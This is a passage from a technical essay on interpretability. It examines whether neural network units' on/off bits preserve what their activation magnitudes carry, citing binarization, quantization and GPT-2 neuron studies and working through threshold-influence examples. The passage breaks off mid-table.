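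One of Jamil's arguments for bits is that rescaling doesn't change them. If we multiply the example unit's weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same outputs. The unit's activations change from 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 to 5, 15 and 25, while its bits stay the same. This is a good reason not to compare raw magnitudes between units, but it doesn't justify ignoring magnitudes within a unit. The largest activation is still five times the smallest and has five times the effect on the next layer's weighted sums.

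### Two levels in one layer

The experiments so far left the original network's activations alone or gave its gates to a second network. Blot and colleagues changed the network itself. In the retraining experiment described earlier, they gave one layer of a classifier two-valued units and let the layers above adapt. These are the accuracies of four classifiers on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Original | Late layer on two levels | Middle layer on two levels | First layer on two levels |
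|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 64.7% | 64.9% | 62.5% | 61.1% |
| AlexNet | 83.3% | 82.7% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| Inception | 91.3% | 91.4% | 90.9% | 90.2% |
| ResNet | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |

The largest drop in accuracy was 3.6 points. Every network lost the most accuracy when the first layer was the two-valued one, even though this left the most layers above it to adapt. For accurate networks, a small drop can still be a large relative increase in mistakes. The ResNet's error rate, for example, rose by nearly a fifth, from 6.8% to 8.0%.

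There are two reasons to think the true loss in performance is somewhat larger. First, the two-valued networks were compared with the original networks rather than with ReLU networks given the same extra training. In two cases the two-valued version did slightly better, which may be chance or a benefit of the extra training. Second, in a ResNet, connections that skip over layers can carry graded values past the two-valued layer.

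Blot and colleagues also defined the bit differently from usual. They averaged each unit's positive pre-activations and used the average as both the threshold and the "on" value. For the example unit, with all eight inputs equally common, the average is (0.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 2.5)/4 = 1.5. The unit then outputs 0 when h is 0.5, and 1.5 when h is 1.5 or 2.5. Its bit is now x1 AND (x2 OR x3) instead of a copy of x1.

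This choice keeps more of the unit's output than a threshold of 0. The errors are 0.5 on one input and 1 on another, so the mean squared error is (0.25 + 1)/8 ≈ 0.16, or 19% of the variance of h, compared with 31% for a threshold of 0 and the best possible "on" value. The experiment is therefore evidence that some bit per unit contains most of what the later layers need, but that bit may not record whether the unit fires.

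A second result from the same work is arguably better evidence that graded variation is unnecessary. SHADE is a penalty that Blot and colleagues add during training. It treats each pre-activation as probably "on" or probably "off" and penalizes the spread within each group, which pushes units towards two levels. All four networks were more accurate with the penalty than without it. The small network rose from 64.7% to 70.5% and the ResNet from 93.0% to 93.9%, and in each case SHADE did at least as well as two common alternatives, weight decay and dropout. So some of the variation in magnitude seems to be noise for the task. But a network can also reduce the penalty by making all its pre-activations smaller, so the gain may not come from units becoming more like switches.

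### Binary features in language models

Language models are a harder test, because each layer has to support predictions about every kind of text. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, binarized the features of sparse coders rather than a model's own units. Sparse coders are separate networks trained to imitate part of a model using a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active on any token. Active features ordinarily vary in strength, but in the binary version each feature is 1 or 0, so it adds either one fixed set of numbers to the output or nothing.

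Keeping only the bits was a response to a problem with weak activations. In SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, one ordinary feature responded to documentation inside Python code in the top 70% of its range, but to all sorts of text below that. A feature whose strength is always 1 when it is on can't have a second, vaguer meaning at low strengths.

To score a feature, Quirke and colleagues had a language model write a description of it and then use the description to predict where the feature is active. On average, binary features scored better. But when they replaced layers with the coders that imitate them, the binary coders raised the model's prediction loss more. This happened even though training had chosen the best fixed output for each feature, and even though most of the coders had a linear connection that carried graded values straight from the layer's input to its output.

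The improvement in scores also disappeared in SmolLM2-135M when features were weighted by how often they were active. Binary coders had more features that were active extremely often, one of them on over half of all tokens, and these were hard to describe. In the layer examined, no feature from an ordinary coder was active on more than 10% of tokens. To illustrate the weighting with made-up numbers, if nine features score 0.9 and are each active on 0.1% of tokens, and a tenth scores 0.5 and is active on 50%, the plain average is 0.86 and the weighted average is 0.51.

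Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information formerly held in weak activations moved into these very frequent features. That would fit with the fact that several bits can stand in for one magnitude, but they did not test it directly. The hard-to-describe features also matter to the model. The team sorted the features of one binary coder by score, divided them into groups with equal total activity and removed one group at a time. Each removal affected the model's loss by about the same amount, except for two groups with very high scores.

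Two further results are more favourable to bits. In the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, binary features kept their lead after weighting, with 0.80 against 0.66 on one test and 0.70 against 0.67 on another, but these figures come from a single training run. Although the model as a whole ran worse on binary features, they also did well in sparse probing, where a small classifier detects a concept from a few features. They scored higher than ordinary features in three of the four layers tested, for example 66.9 against 60.3 in layer 9, and lower in the first layer, with 64.5 against 69.4.

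### Language models with one-bit activations

Engineers store activations in fewer bits for a separate reason: low-precision arithmetic uses less computing power. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, a 4-bit number 16 and a 1-bit number two. Engineers can train a model at low precision from the start or convert a finished model, and the chances of success differ greatly between the two methods.

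Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *QuEST*, did the former. They trained language models of 30 to 800 million parameters from scratch, with both weights and activations reduced to as little as one bit in the layers' multiplications. Training was stable even at one bit, and larger models were predictably better. To measure the cost, they fitted a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters, D tokens of training text and P bits of precision:

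L = A/(N · eff(P))^α + B/D^β + E.

A, B, E, α and β are constants, and eff(P) is the fraction of the parameters that effectively remains at that precision.

| Bits per weight and activation | eff(P) | Effective size of a model with 800 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 16 million |
| 2 | 0.16 | 128 million |
| 3 | 0.43 | 344 million |
| 4 | 0.70 | 560 million |
| 8 | 1.02 | 816 million |
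| 16 | 1.00 | 800 million |

By this formula, a one-bit model with 800 million parameters predicts text about as well as a 16-bit model with 16 million, given the same amount of training text. So a language model can learn to work with two-valued activations, but it must be much larger to predict text equally well.

This figure covers one-bit weights as well as one-bit activations. The activations probably account for a good part of it, because one-bit weights were competitive with three-bit weights when Panferov and colleagues left the activations at full precision.

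The activation bits in these models also don't record whether individual units are on or off. Before rounding, the method applies a Hadamard transform, which replaces the activations with sums and differences of many of them. With two activations, it would compute their sum and their difference, apart from a scaling factor, and the bit for the difference would record which activation is larger. The method also multiplies the bits by a graded scale factor based on the typical size of the activations. The weighted sums that follow are graded too, until the next rounding.

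Converting a finished model is much harder. Panferov and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that the best conversion methods were still far from recovering full accuracy at 4 bits, which allow eight times as many levels as an on/off description. *Rethinking 1-bit Optimization Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) goes down to one bit, though for weights and not activations. When it reduces a trained model's weights to their signs, the loss starts above 10, close to that of an untrained model (guessing uniformly among 32,000 tokens gives a loss of ln 32,000 ≈ 10.4). The model then needs further training, in which the remaining weights adapt to the change.

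In the image experiments too, accuracy stayed close to the original only when a new value network, a classifier trained on activation patterns or the retrained upper layers had learned to use the bits. Together, these results are good evidence that bits contain most of the information needed to classify an image. But none of the experiments ran a network's original later layers on the bits of its own units, so the results don't show how much those layers rely on magnitude.

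## What the magnitude carries beyond firing

What an activation's magnitude represents partly determines how much a trained network's later layers rely on it. Suppose a unit that responds to snow has an activation of 5 on a clear picture of a ski slope and 0.5 on a second picture. The lower value could mean that the second picture is blurred and may not show snow at all, or that it clearly shows snow, but only a small patch. Either way, the bit is 1 for both pictures.

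### What a magnitude can mean

The example unit, h = x1(0.5 + x2 + x3), can be interpreted in several ways, depending on what its inputs stand for. Suppose x1 is 1 when the word "bank" appears, and x2 and x3 are each 1 when a particular clue that it means a riverbank is present. The two meanings of "bank" are equally common. Each clue is present 80% of the time when the word means a riverbank and 20% of the time when it doesn't, and the clues are independent given the meaning. The probability that "bank" means a riverbank is then 6% when h is 0.5, 50% when h is 1.5 and 94% when h is 2.5. In this interpretation, the magnitude gives the strength of the evidence for a yes/no fact, while the on/off bit records only that the word appeared.

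The magnitude can also represent an amount. Suppose x1 is 1 inside a list in a computer program, and x2 and x3 are each 1 for one further level of brackets. Then h − 0.5 is the number of extra levels.

With slightly different weights, the magnitude can identify which of several patterns is present. The unit ReLU(4x1 + x2 + 2x3 − 3.5) is also on exactly when x1 is 1, but it outputs a different value for each combination of x2 and x3 (0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5), so a higher value doesn't necessarily mean that more of something is present.

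All of these interpretations concern the unit's inputs, not how later layers use the magnitude. If a later unit has a weight of 4 on h, then h values of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 add 2, 6 and 10 to its pre-activation, so the magnitude sets the size of the effect. But if h goes only to a step unit that turns on above 0.2, the rest of the network behaves the same whether h is 0.5 or 2.5, so h can track an amount perfectly without the network using it.

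The interventions in this table keep the unit on and change only its value:

| What the magnitude carries | What one would observe | What would happen if one raised or swapped the value |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of evidence | The fact is true more often at higher activations | The model treats the fact as more certain |
| An amount | The activation varies with the quantity even when the thing is certainly there | The model behaves as if there were more of it |
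| Which pattern is present | Different patterns occur at different levels | The model behaves as if another pattern were present |
| Size of the effect | Larger activations go with larger changes in later layers | Later activations or outputs change by a matching amount |
| Variation that nothing uses | The activation may or may not correlate with anything | Nothing changes |

For the snow unit, a clear photograph of a small patch of snow and a blurred photograph of a snowfield would distinguish between the interpretations in the first two rows. The clear patch should give the higher activation if the magnitude represents evidence of snow, and the blurred snowfield should if it represents the amount of snow.

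### Evidence and amounts in language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found units that suggest both interpretations. They compared existing copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting weights and looked for units that activate on the same text in each copy.

In the second half of GPT-2 Medium, many units raise the probability of a particular group of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. At the very end of the model, units that lower such probabilities become more common. Yet the units that make years less likely are active far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues think that these units activate when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several of them, with partly independent errors, together give a well-calibrated estimate. If so, the magnitudes might represent the strength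 of the evidence. But on/off bits also record how often the units are active, so this observation only weakly supports the idea that a single unit's magnitude carries the evidence.

There is more direct evidence that the magnitude of an activation can represent an amount. In the first three layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons whose activation depends on a token's position in the text, regardless of the token. An on/off bit could record only whether the position falls within certain ranges.

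*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models that learned to predict Python code with most of their weights at zero, which leaves few connections to trace. The researchers made up 20 small tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark, and cut the model down to a small circuit for each. They argue that, besides showing that a feature is active exactly when a concept is present, one must explain how strongly it is active or claim that the strength doesn't matter. Quirke and colleagues similarly worried, when they binarized sparse features, that a feature's exact strength might hide information that nobody can interpret.

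The researchers tested the claim that the degree of activation doesn't matter by giving every node in a circuit just two output levels. A node here is a unit or another single number inside the model, such as one channel of an attention head. For each node, they tried cut-offs a quarter, half and three quarters of the way between its lowest and highest activation, chose the best, and initially set the two levels to the average activation on each side of it. Training then gradually sharpened the node's response into a step.

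The circuits could often still do their tasks. The results were noisy, but models with more parameters and the same number of nonzero weights generally did better. So the magnitudes of many nodes seem unnecessary for the task. But these circuits each do one narrow task, in models built to be simple, and a node's magnitude might matter for other tasks.

Some nodes had magnitudes that were easy to interpret but didn't seem to fit into two levels. In a bracket-counting task, one node had three meaningful values, for being outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Any single threshold merges two of these, so representing all three takes two bits instead of one.

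The values of other nodes grew steadily through the text, especially in the "keys" of attention heads. An attention head scores each earlier token by multiplying its key by a query from the current token, then turns the scores into shares of attention. If three successive tokens have scores of 1, 2 and 3, they get 9%, 24% and 67% of the attention, so the most recent token gets the most. If all three keys were "on", each token would get a third. Here the magnitude is an amount (how far into the text a token is), and it also determines how much attention the token gets.

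### One neuron, several concepts

Oikarinen and Weng found that an image channel mentioned earlier responded to snow at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Gurnee and colleagues found a milder case in GPT-2. For 18 of the 26 letters, some unit activates most strongly on the letter by itself and less strongly on tokens that begin with it, but a threshold at zero would give the same bit for both.

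Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, argue that such ranges are common in language models. They used texts with known labels: news articles on four topics, short texts expressing different emotions, encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, and two sets of reviews. For each neuron, the activations on texts with the same label formed roughly a bell curve, and the curves for different labels often had different centres. In Llama-3.2-3B, between 91% and nearly 100% of neurons, depending on the dataset, had cumulative curves that stayed within 10 percentage points of a normal distribution's.

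The neurons in these results are coordinates of the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. In GPT-2 or Llama, each coordinate is a running sum of contributions from many parts of the model, and no activation function cuts it off at zero. A coordinate whose values form a bell curve centred on −2 has no natural off state. These neurons are therefore not units in the sense used so far, and the results can't show what is lost when a ReLU or GELU unit is reduced to its on/off bit.

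To test whether these ranges matter, Haider and colleagues tried to erase one label while leaving the others alone. They defined a label's range as its mean activation plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations, which covers almost 99% of a bell curve. In the second-to-last layer, they selected the neurons with the largest average activation for the label, taking half of the layer's neurons in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama. In one version of the test they set these neurons to 0 on every input, and in the other they set a neuron to 0 only when its activation was inside the label's range.

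The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model and texts | Target label, whole neuron | Target label, range only | Other labels, whole neuron | Other labels, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
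| Llama, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Performance on the target label fell about equally whether the intervention covered whole neurons or only the range, but performance on the other labels fell less when it was limited to the range. Limiting it also preserved general abilities better. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 7.0 before the interventions and rose to between 11.6 and 12.8 with whole neurons set to 0, but only to about 8 with ranges. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.53 before the interventions, 0.51 to 0.53 with whole neurons set to 0, and 0.53 to 0.54 with ranges.

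Part of this advantage should appear even if the network doesn't treat the ranges as separate signals. The range contains nearly all of the target label's activations, so setting it to 0 should harm performance on that label as much as setting all the neuron's activations to 0. It leaves some activations of the other labels unchanged, so performance on those should fall less. The size of the difference depends on how much the labels' activations overlap. If two labels have equally wide bell curves one standard deviation apart, the range for the first label contains 93% of the second label's activations. If the curves are four standard deviations apart, it contains 7%. A more demanding comparison would set to 0 a range that is equally common but doesn't match the target label.

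The overlap in Llama is large, although Haider and colleagues call it minimal in their abstract. In their measurements for the emotion texts, 42% of the pairs compared overlapped by more than 75%, and only 4% by less than 25%. This fits the damage to other emotions, which lost 59 points even with the range-limited version. The separation is much better in BERT, an older language model that they had trained further on the labels, where 86% of pairs overlapped by less than 25% on the encyclopedia texts. GPT-2, also trained further on the labels, was in between. Its curves overlapped heavily in the early layers and began to separate at about the fifth.

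An activation's magnitude can help identify which concept is present, most clearly near the output of a model trained to tell those concepts apart. In Llama, a single coordinate usually provides only weak evidence, and the model would have to combine many of them.

### Decisions and amounts in GPT-2's last layer

Balogh claims that the last layer of GPT-2 Small performs "binary routing of continuous signals", in which bits determine whether a token needs the layer's nonlinear processing and magnitudes carry information about how much of it the token needs.

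Part of his evidence is the readout test described earlier, in which eight units predicted whether a token was in the most nonlinear quarter about as well from bits (79.2%) as from full activations (78.8%). He had picked the units whose firing rates differed most between tokens that the layer handled linearly and tokens that were slightly nonlinear. Neither version did much better than always answering "no". In a similar test, a small decision tree that used bits was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 74.7% for always giving the more common answer. The bits contain some information about the decision, but the eight units don't predict it well in either form, so the test can't show that magnitudes are irrelevant.

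Magnitudes helped predict the size of the layer's output, raising the share of variance explained (R²) from 0.22 to 0.36. This is unsurprising, because the output is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, and larger activations tend to make that sum larger.

Balogh's other main finding concerns the unit mentioned earlier, number 2123, which turns on mainly when seven usually active units are off. Only one of these eight units is also in the first group. To check that this pattern didn't depend on his threshold of 0.1, he repeated the analysis with four others:

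| Threshold | Unit 2123 on | The seven units on, on average | Fall in unit 2123's firing rate from "none of the seven on" to "all on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13.1% | 79.2% | 96.4 points |
| 0.05 | 12.2% | 77.2% | 95.9 points |
| 0.1 | 11.3% | 74.5% | 94.3 points |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 50.9% | 66.3 points |
| 1.0 | 6.2% | 23.4% | 23.0 points |

At every threshold, unit 2123 was on less often when more of the seven were on. This pattern is almost the same for thresholds up to 0.1 but much weaker at 1.0.

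As a first control, Balogh ran 1,000 trials, each time picking at random seven units that are on more than half the time and one that is on 1% to 10% of the time. The largest fall in any trial was 53.5 points, compared with 94.3 for the real group. But 22% of the random groups beat the real one on a simpler measure, how rarely the eighth unit is on together with one of the others, so that part of the pattern is mostly a result of how often the units are on. The comparison also favours the real group, because Balogh found it by searching all 3,072 units for extreme differences but did no such search for the random groups.

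As a second control, he ran the same analysis on a GPT-2 Small with random weights. Unit 2123 was on for about 78% of tokens, regardless of how many of the seven were on. The trained model's particular pattern clearly comes from training. But unit 2123 has no special role in an untrained model, so a fairer control would have searched that model for its own best group.

The failure to find the pattern in GPT-2 Medium and Large has the same weakness. Balogh looked at units with the same numbers as in GPT-2 Small, but they are unrelated and have different weights. In Medium, unit 2123 was on for about 2% of tokens regardless of the others. In Large, it was on slightly more often when more of the seven were on, the opposite of the original pattern. He lists the failure as a limitation and suggests that small layers may be forced into sharper switching because they have fewer units. That may be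 right, but a test of unrelated units is weak evidence either way.

The on/off bits of the seven units do indicate where the layer matters. Removing the whole layer's output raised perplexity by 43.3% at tokens where none of the seven were on, and by 10.1% where all were. Unit 2123 itself contributes little to this difference. Setting it to 0 barely changed perplexity, and forcing it on when all seven were on had no measurable effect.

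*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), a follow-up paper, reports that unit 2123's activations have two peaks, one near 0.3 and one above 1.5. The absolute value of the activation exceeds 0.1 on 70.9% of tokens, and the activation itself exceeds 1.0 on 11.3%. The first paper gave 11.3% for a threshold of 0.1 and 6.2% for a threshold of 1.0. Using absolute values could explain part of the gap, because GELU outputs between −0.1 and −0.17 then count as on. It can't explain the peak near 0.3, since GELU never goes that far below zero. If the follow-up is right, the useful distinction is between weakly and strongly on. One bit could still capture that distinction with a threshold of 1.0, but not by recording whether the unit fires at all.

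Although each unit contributes only one bit, the number of units that are on can also carry a graded quantity. In the follow-up, this count measured how predictable the text was. The probability the model assigned to its top choice before the layer rose from 0.057 when none of the seven units were on to 0.249 when all were.

### Changing the magnitude while the unit stays on

Someone who favours an on/off description can reply that the network may not use the information a separate predictor decodes from a magnitude. The predictor can draw on any difference in activations that correlates with the answer, including differences that later layers don't use.

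*Darkness Visible* describes a large signal with little average effect. When unit 2123 is strongly active, it and four others that are on at almost the same times account for 54% of the size of the layer's output. Removing all five raised perplexity by only 0.2%, while removing ten other units that produced 23% of the output raised it by 1.3%. But units with little average effect can still matter in some contexts. Removing the five raised perplexity by 2.4% where few of the seven usual units were on and lowered it by 0.4% where most were on.

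Removing a unit also erases its bit, so a cleaner test keeps the unit on and changes only its value. Gurnee and colleagues did this with a unit in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium that has unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on how the model ranks tokens. They fixed its activation at larger and larger values and compared it with 20 random units. The order of the candidate tokens barely changed, but the model's predictions became less certain.

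Just before the prediction, the model divides its final vector by the vector's standard deviation. The unit adds a large component that doesn't favour any token. This increases the standard deviation, so all the scores shrink and the probabilities move closer together. In a made-up example, the other components have a variance of 1, the unit adds the square of its activation to that variance, and two tokens have scores of 2 and 0 before the division. The first token gets 88% when the unit is at 0. It gets 80% when the unit is at 1 and 65% when the unit is at 3, although the on/off bit is the same in both cases.

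Other units in this model control how much an attention head attends to the first token of the text. The higher the unit's activation, the more attention that token gets and the smaller the head's output, because heads take very little information from the first token.

In both cases, the magnitude clearly sets the size of an effect, but this doesn't settle whether the model uses the magnitude for that purpose. Gurnee and colleagues point out that setting a unit's activation by hand doesn't prove that the model ordinarily uses the unit to express uncertainty, and in some cases a higher activation made the model more certain.

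In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomized the magnitudes of all the activations in a network at once. They split each activation into its sign and its magnitude (absolute value), so their bit records whether the activation is above zero, and "off" units can have a magnitude too. They first ran an image through the network and stored every sign. Then they ran the same image again, replacing every magnitude with a random number and forcing every unit to keep its stored sign.

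Residual networks, in which connections skip over layers, still classified 93–95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Plain networks trained on photographs of house numbers lost about 36 percentage points of accuracy with ReLU, 34 with GELU, 32 with SiLU and 2 with tanh. When Göring and colleagues instead flipped the signs of a random 20% of units and kept their magnitudes, every network's accuracy fell to roughly 10%, the level of guessing.

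The two interventions differ in how errors spread. Errors from flipped signs spread through later layers and can flip more signs, but when magnitudes are randomized, the stored signs prevent further flips. This removes one of the main effects a magnitude can have, which is to help determine which later units turn on. For example, if a later unit is on when the example unit h exceeds 1, and h falls from 2.5 to 0.4, the later unit would ordinarily turn off, but in the experiment its stored sign keeps it on. Göring and colleagues chose this design to test what magnitudes contribute beyond the signs, so the result doesn't show that a network could work out the right signs without magnitudes.

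When every magnitude in a plain network is randomized, earlier layers affect the output only through the stored signs of the last hidden layer. The experiment therefore tests whether the final weights can classify an image from those signs and random magnitudes.

The test is also too harsh on bits in another way. A GELU unit outputs 0.84 for a pre-activation of 1 and −0.16 for −1, so "off" normally means close to zero. The random numbers have an average size of 0.8 whether the unit is on or off, which gives many off units a large negative output. A tanh unit outputs 0.76 and −0.76 for the same pre-activations, so its output is equally large in both states. Networks whose units are more asymmetric lose more, as Göring and colleagues note. Much of the loss with ReLU, GELU and SiLU may therefore come from giving off units large outputs rather than from removing the differences among on units.

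A calculation in the same paper avoids this problem. It applies two-level substitution to the last hidden layer, replacing each activation with one of two fixed values, the unit's average when positive or its average when not, without retraining the final weights. In SiLU networks trained on CIFAR-10, the predicted class changed for fewer than 10% of images once the network was wide and deep enough. For the house numbers, networks with one hidden layer kept the same prediction on less than 35% of images at any width tested. With 128 units per layer, the share rose from about 50% with two hidden layers to about 85% with four.

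Width helps because the errors from ignoring magnitude partly cancel. Suppose each unit adds an average of 0.1 to the correct class's lead, and ignoring its magnitude causes an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 units, the lead is 10 and the total error has a standard deviation of 5. With 10,000 units, the lead is 1,000 and the standard deviation is only 50. The errors seemed nearly independent in networks with up to 256 units per layer. In wider networks, the average correlation between errors sometimes reached about 0.6, partly because most units were always on or always off, and the bits of such units don't help tell images apart.

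In small image classifiers, the final step can often work without the magnitudes of individual units. This is most expected at the final step, which only has to add up many units and choose among ten classes. Göring and colleagues leave language models to future work.

The little evidence there is suggests that language models tolerate such changes less well. *SpikingMamba* (2025) converts Mamba2, a language model that uses a running summary of the text instead of attention, into a network that communicates through pulses. In one test, clamping activations to 0 or 1 reduced average accuracy across several tasks by up to 9.7%. In the deeper layers, a few activations are far larger than the rest, and the clamp reduced them all to 1. The loss may therefore reflect a poor choice of "on" value as well as the missing variation. Repeating the test with a separate "on" value for each channel would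 show how much each cause contributes.

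## How thresholding hides some inputs and exaggerates others

An activation bit does not reflect inputs that affect only the activation's magnitude, such as x2 and x3 in the example unit. Thresholding can also make an input that barely changes the activation look as important as the one with the largest effect. To measure either distortion, we need one definition of importance for bits and another for real-valued outputs.

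### Influence and variance share

The influence of an input on a Boolean function f is the probability that flipping the input flips the output. Ghoukasian and Kratsios write it as

Inf_i(f) = Pr[f(X) ≠ f(X with input i flipped)],

where X is a random input. One can draw X uniformly, so that every combination of bits is equally likely, or from the distribution that the unit encounters in use. Under the uniform distribution, an influence of zero means that f doesn't depend on the input at all. Under other distributions it may only mean that the combinations for which the input matters never occur.

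For a real-valued output, the variance share of an input is the fraction of the output's variance that is due to it. To compute it, hold all the other inputs fixed, let this one vary, and take the variance of the output. Then average over the settings of the other inputs and divide by the output's total variance. For a weighted sum of independent inputs, this is

w_i² Var(x_i) / (w_1² Var(x_1) + … + w_n² Var(x_n)).

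If each input is −1 or 1 with equal probability, all the input variances are 1, and the share is the input's squared weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. The shares then add up to 100%, but they can add up to more when inputs interact. In the example unit, x1 has 85% and x2 and x3 have 15% each, for a total of 115%, because x2 and x3 only have an effect when x1 is on.

The influence on a bit and the variance share come from nearly the same calculation, but the influence on a bit is calculated after thresholding. *On the sum of L1 influences* (2013) describes two ways to extend influence to real-valued functions, called L1 and L2 influence. With inputs of −1 and 1, L1 influence is the average of half the absolute change in the output when an input flips, and L2 influence is the average of the square of half the change. If the output is also −1 or 1, both equal the ordinary influence.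 Dividing the L2 influence by the output's variance gives the variance share.

Thresholding can hide an input completely. In the sum 3x1 + x2 + x3, where each input is −1 or 1, the inputs account for 9/11, 1/11 and 1/11 of the variance, or about 82%, 9% and 9%. The sum is 1, 3 or 5 when x1 is 1, and −1, −3 or −5 when x1 is −1, so its sign always equals x1. The inputs' influences on the sign are therefore 1, 0 and 0.

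Both sets of numbers are correct. The influences measure how often changing each input would flip the sign, which is all that matters to a later unit that receives only the sign. The variance shares measure how much each input contributes to the spread in the sum, which matters to a later unit that multiplies the sum by a weight.

Changing the weight of x1 shows how loosely the two are connected:

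| Weight of x1 | Variance shares of x1, x2, x3 | Influences on the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.98%, 0.01%, 0.01% | 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 82%, 9%, 9% | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2.1 | 69%, 16%, 16% | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1.9 | 64%, 18%, 18% | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |

Infinitely many sets of weights define the same Boolean function, as *Fourier Entropy-Influence Conjecture for Random Linear Threshold Functions* (2019) points out. Here, the sign equals x1 for any weight on x1 above 2, whether the other two inputs together supply almost none of the variance or almost a third. Just below 2, x2 and x3 can together outvote x1, so the sign becomes a majority vote in which all three inputs have equal influence, although their shares of the variance have barely changed.

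With only two inputs, thresholding can hide even more. *Biased halfspaces, noise sensitivity, and local Chernoff inequalities* (2017) gives the example of (4/5)x1 + (3/5)x2, whose sign is always x1. The influence of x2 is zero, but its variance share is 36%. With weights of 1 and 0.99, the second input would supply 49.5% of the variance and still have no influence. If a little more training changed the weights to 0.99 and 1, the sign would always equal x2, so the unit's function would change completely in a Boolean description even though the unit had barely changed.

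### Moving the threshold

Whether an input disappears also depends on the threshold. Take the same sum, 3x1 + x2 + x3, with inputs of 0 or 1. The variance shares are still 82%, 9% and 9%, and the sum can be 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, so there are five places to cut it:

| Cut | The bit is | Influence of x1 | Influence of x2 | Influence of x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | x1 OR x2 OR x3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
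| 1.5 | x1 OR (x2 AND x3) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2.5 | x1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5 | x1 AND (x2 OR x3) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4.5 | x1 AND x2 AND x3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Only the middle cut gives a 1-junta. At the lowest and highest cuts, all three inputs look equally important.

The pattern arises because fixing some of a unit's inputs leaves a unit with the same weights on the other inputs and a shifted threshold, a fact that Shi and colleagues use in one of their proofs. Take the unit that sums 3x1 + x2 + x3. With a cut of 2.5, setting x1 to 0 leaves the condition x2 + x3 > 2.5, which is never true, and setting x1 to 1 leaves x2 + x3 > −0.5, which is always true, so x2 and x3 never affect the output. With a cut of 3.5, setting x1 to 1 leaves x2 + x3 > 0.5, which is x2 OR x3.

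When the inputs are 0 or 1 and the weights are positive, the thresholds that make the bit copy the input with the largest weight form an interval. Its length is the largest weight minus the sum of the others. Here that is 3 − 2 = 1, out of a total range of 5. If the other weights add up to more than the largest, no threshold makes the bit copy that input. The bit of a unit with hundreds of comparable weights is therefore unlikely to be an exact 1-junta (a function of only one input) at any threshold.

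The influences in each column of the table add up to the input's weight, which is 3 for x1 and 1 each for x2 and x3. This is because flipping x1 always changes the sum by 3 and so crosses three of the five cuts, while flipping x2 or x3 crosses one. Each threshold therefore reflects only part of an input's effect. At 2.5, x2 has no influence because flipping it never moves the sum between 2 and 3, but it has some influence at every other cut.

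### One large input and many small ones

A unit in a real network has many more inputs, and a bit that nearly copies one of them is more of a concern than a bit that copies it exactly. Suppose a sum has one input with a weight of 30 and 99 inputs with a weight of 1, all independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1. The large input contributes 900 to the sum's variance, and the small ones together contribute 99. In the second row of the table, the large weight is 10 instead.

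| Weight of the large input | Variance share of the 99 small inputs | How often the large input alone predicts the sign | Influence of the large input | Influence of each small input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.0008 |
| 10 | 50% | 84% | 0.69 | 0.05 |

The small inputs usually cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of about 10. To outweigh a weight of 30 and reverse the sign, they must total more than 30 in the opposite direction, about three standard deviations, which happens on roughly one input in 800. A researcher who tested the rule "the unit is on when the large input is on" on a thousand examples would probably see one or two errors and might well attribute them to noise.

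But the same 99 inputs regularly move the sum by 10 in either direction. Suppose a ReLU unit computes this sum and a later unit turns on only when the result exceeds 35. When the large input is −1, the later unit is practically always off. When the large input is 1, the later unit turns on about 27% of the time, and the small inputs alone determine when. So the rule predicts the second unit poorly, even though it describes the first unit's bit very well.

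With a weight of 10, the one-input rule fails in a noticeable 16% of cases. It leaves out the source of half the variance, yet 84% accuracy could look impressive for such a short formula. *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (Diakonikolas, 2009) proves that every threshold function is close to one that depends on a limited number of inputs. However, "close" means that the two functions' output bits usually agree, so the result doesn't limit how much variance the omitted inputs supply.

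### Replacing an input with a typical value

So far the inputs have been bits, and only the output has gone through a threshold. Binarizing the inputs can hide them in a different way. If an input is usually small but occasionally large, its typical "on" value may be too small to affect the unit, even though its large values do affect it.

For example, let a unit compute ReLU(a + 2b − 1), so that it is on when a + 2b > 1. The input b is 0 or 1, each half the time. The input a is the activation of an earlier ReLU unit that is also on half the time, independently of b. When that unit is on, a is 0.2 in 90% of cases and 5 in the other 10%, so its mean "on" value is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.68.

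| a | b | Share of inputs | a + 2b | Unit | Unit if a is 0.68 whenever it is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
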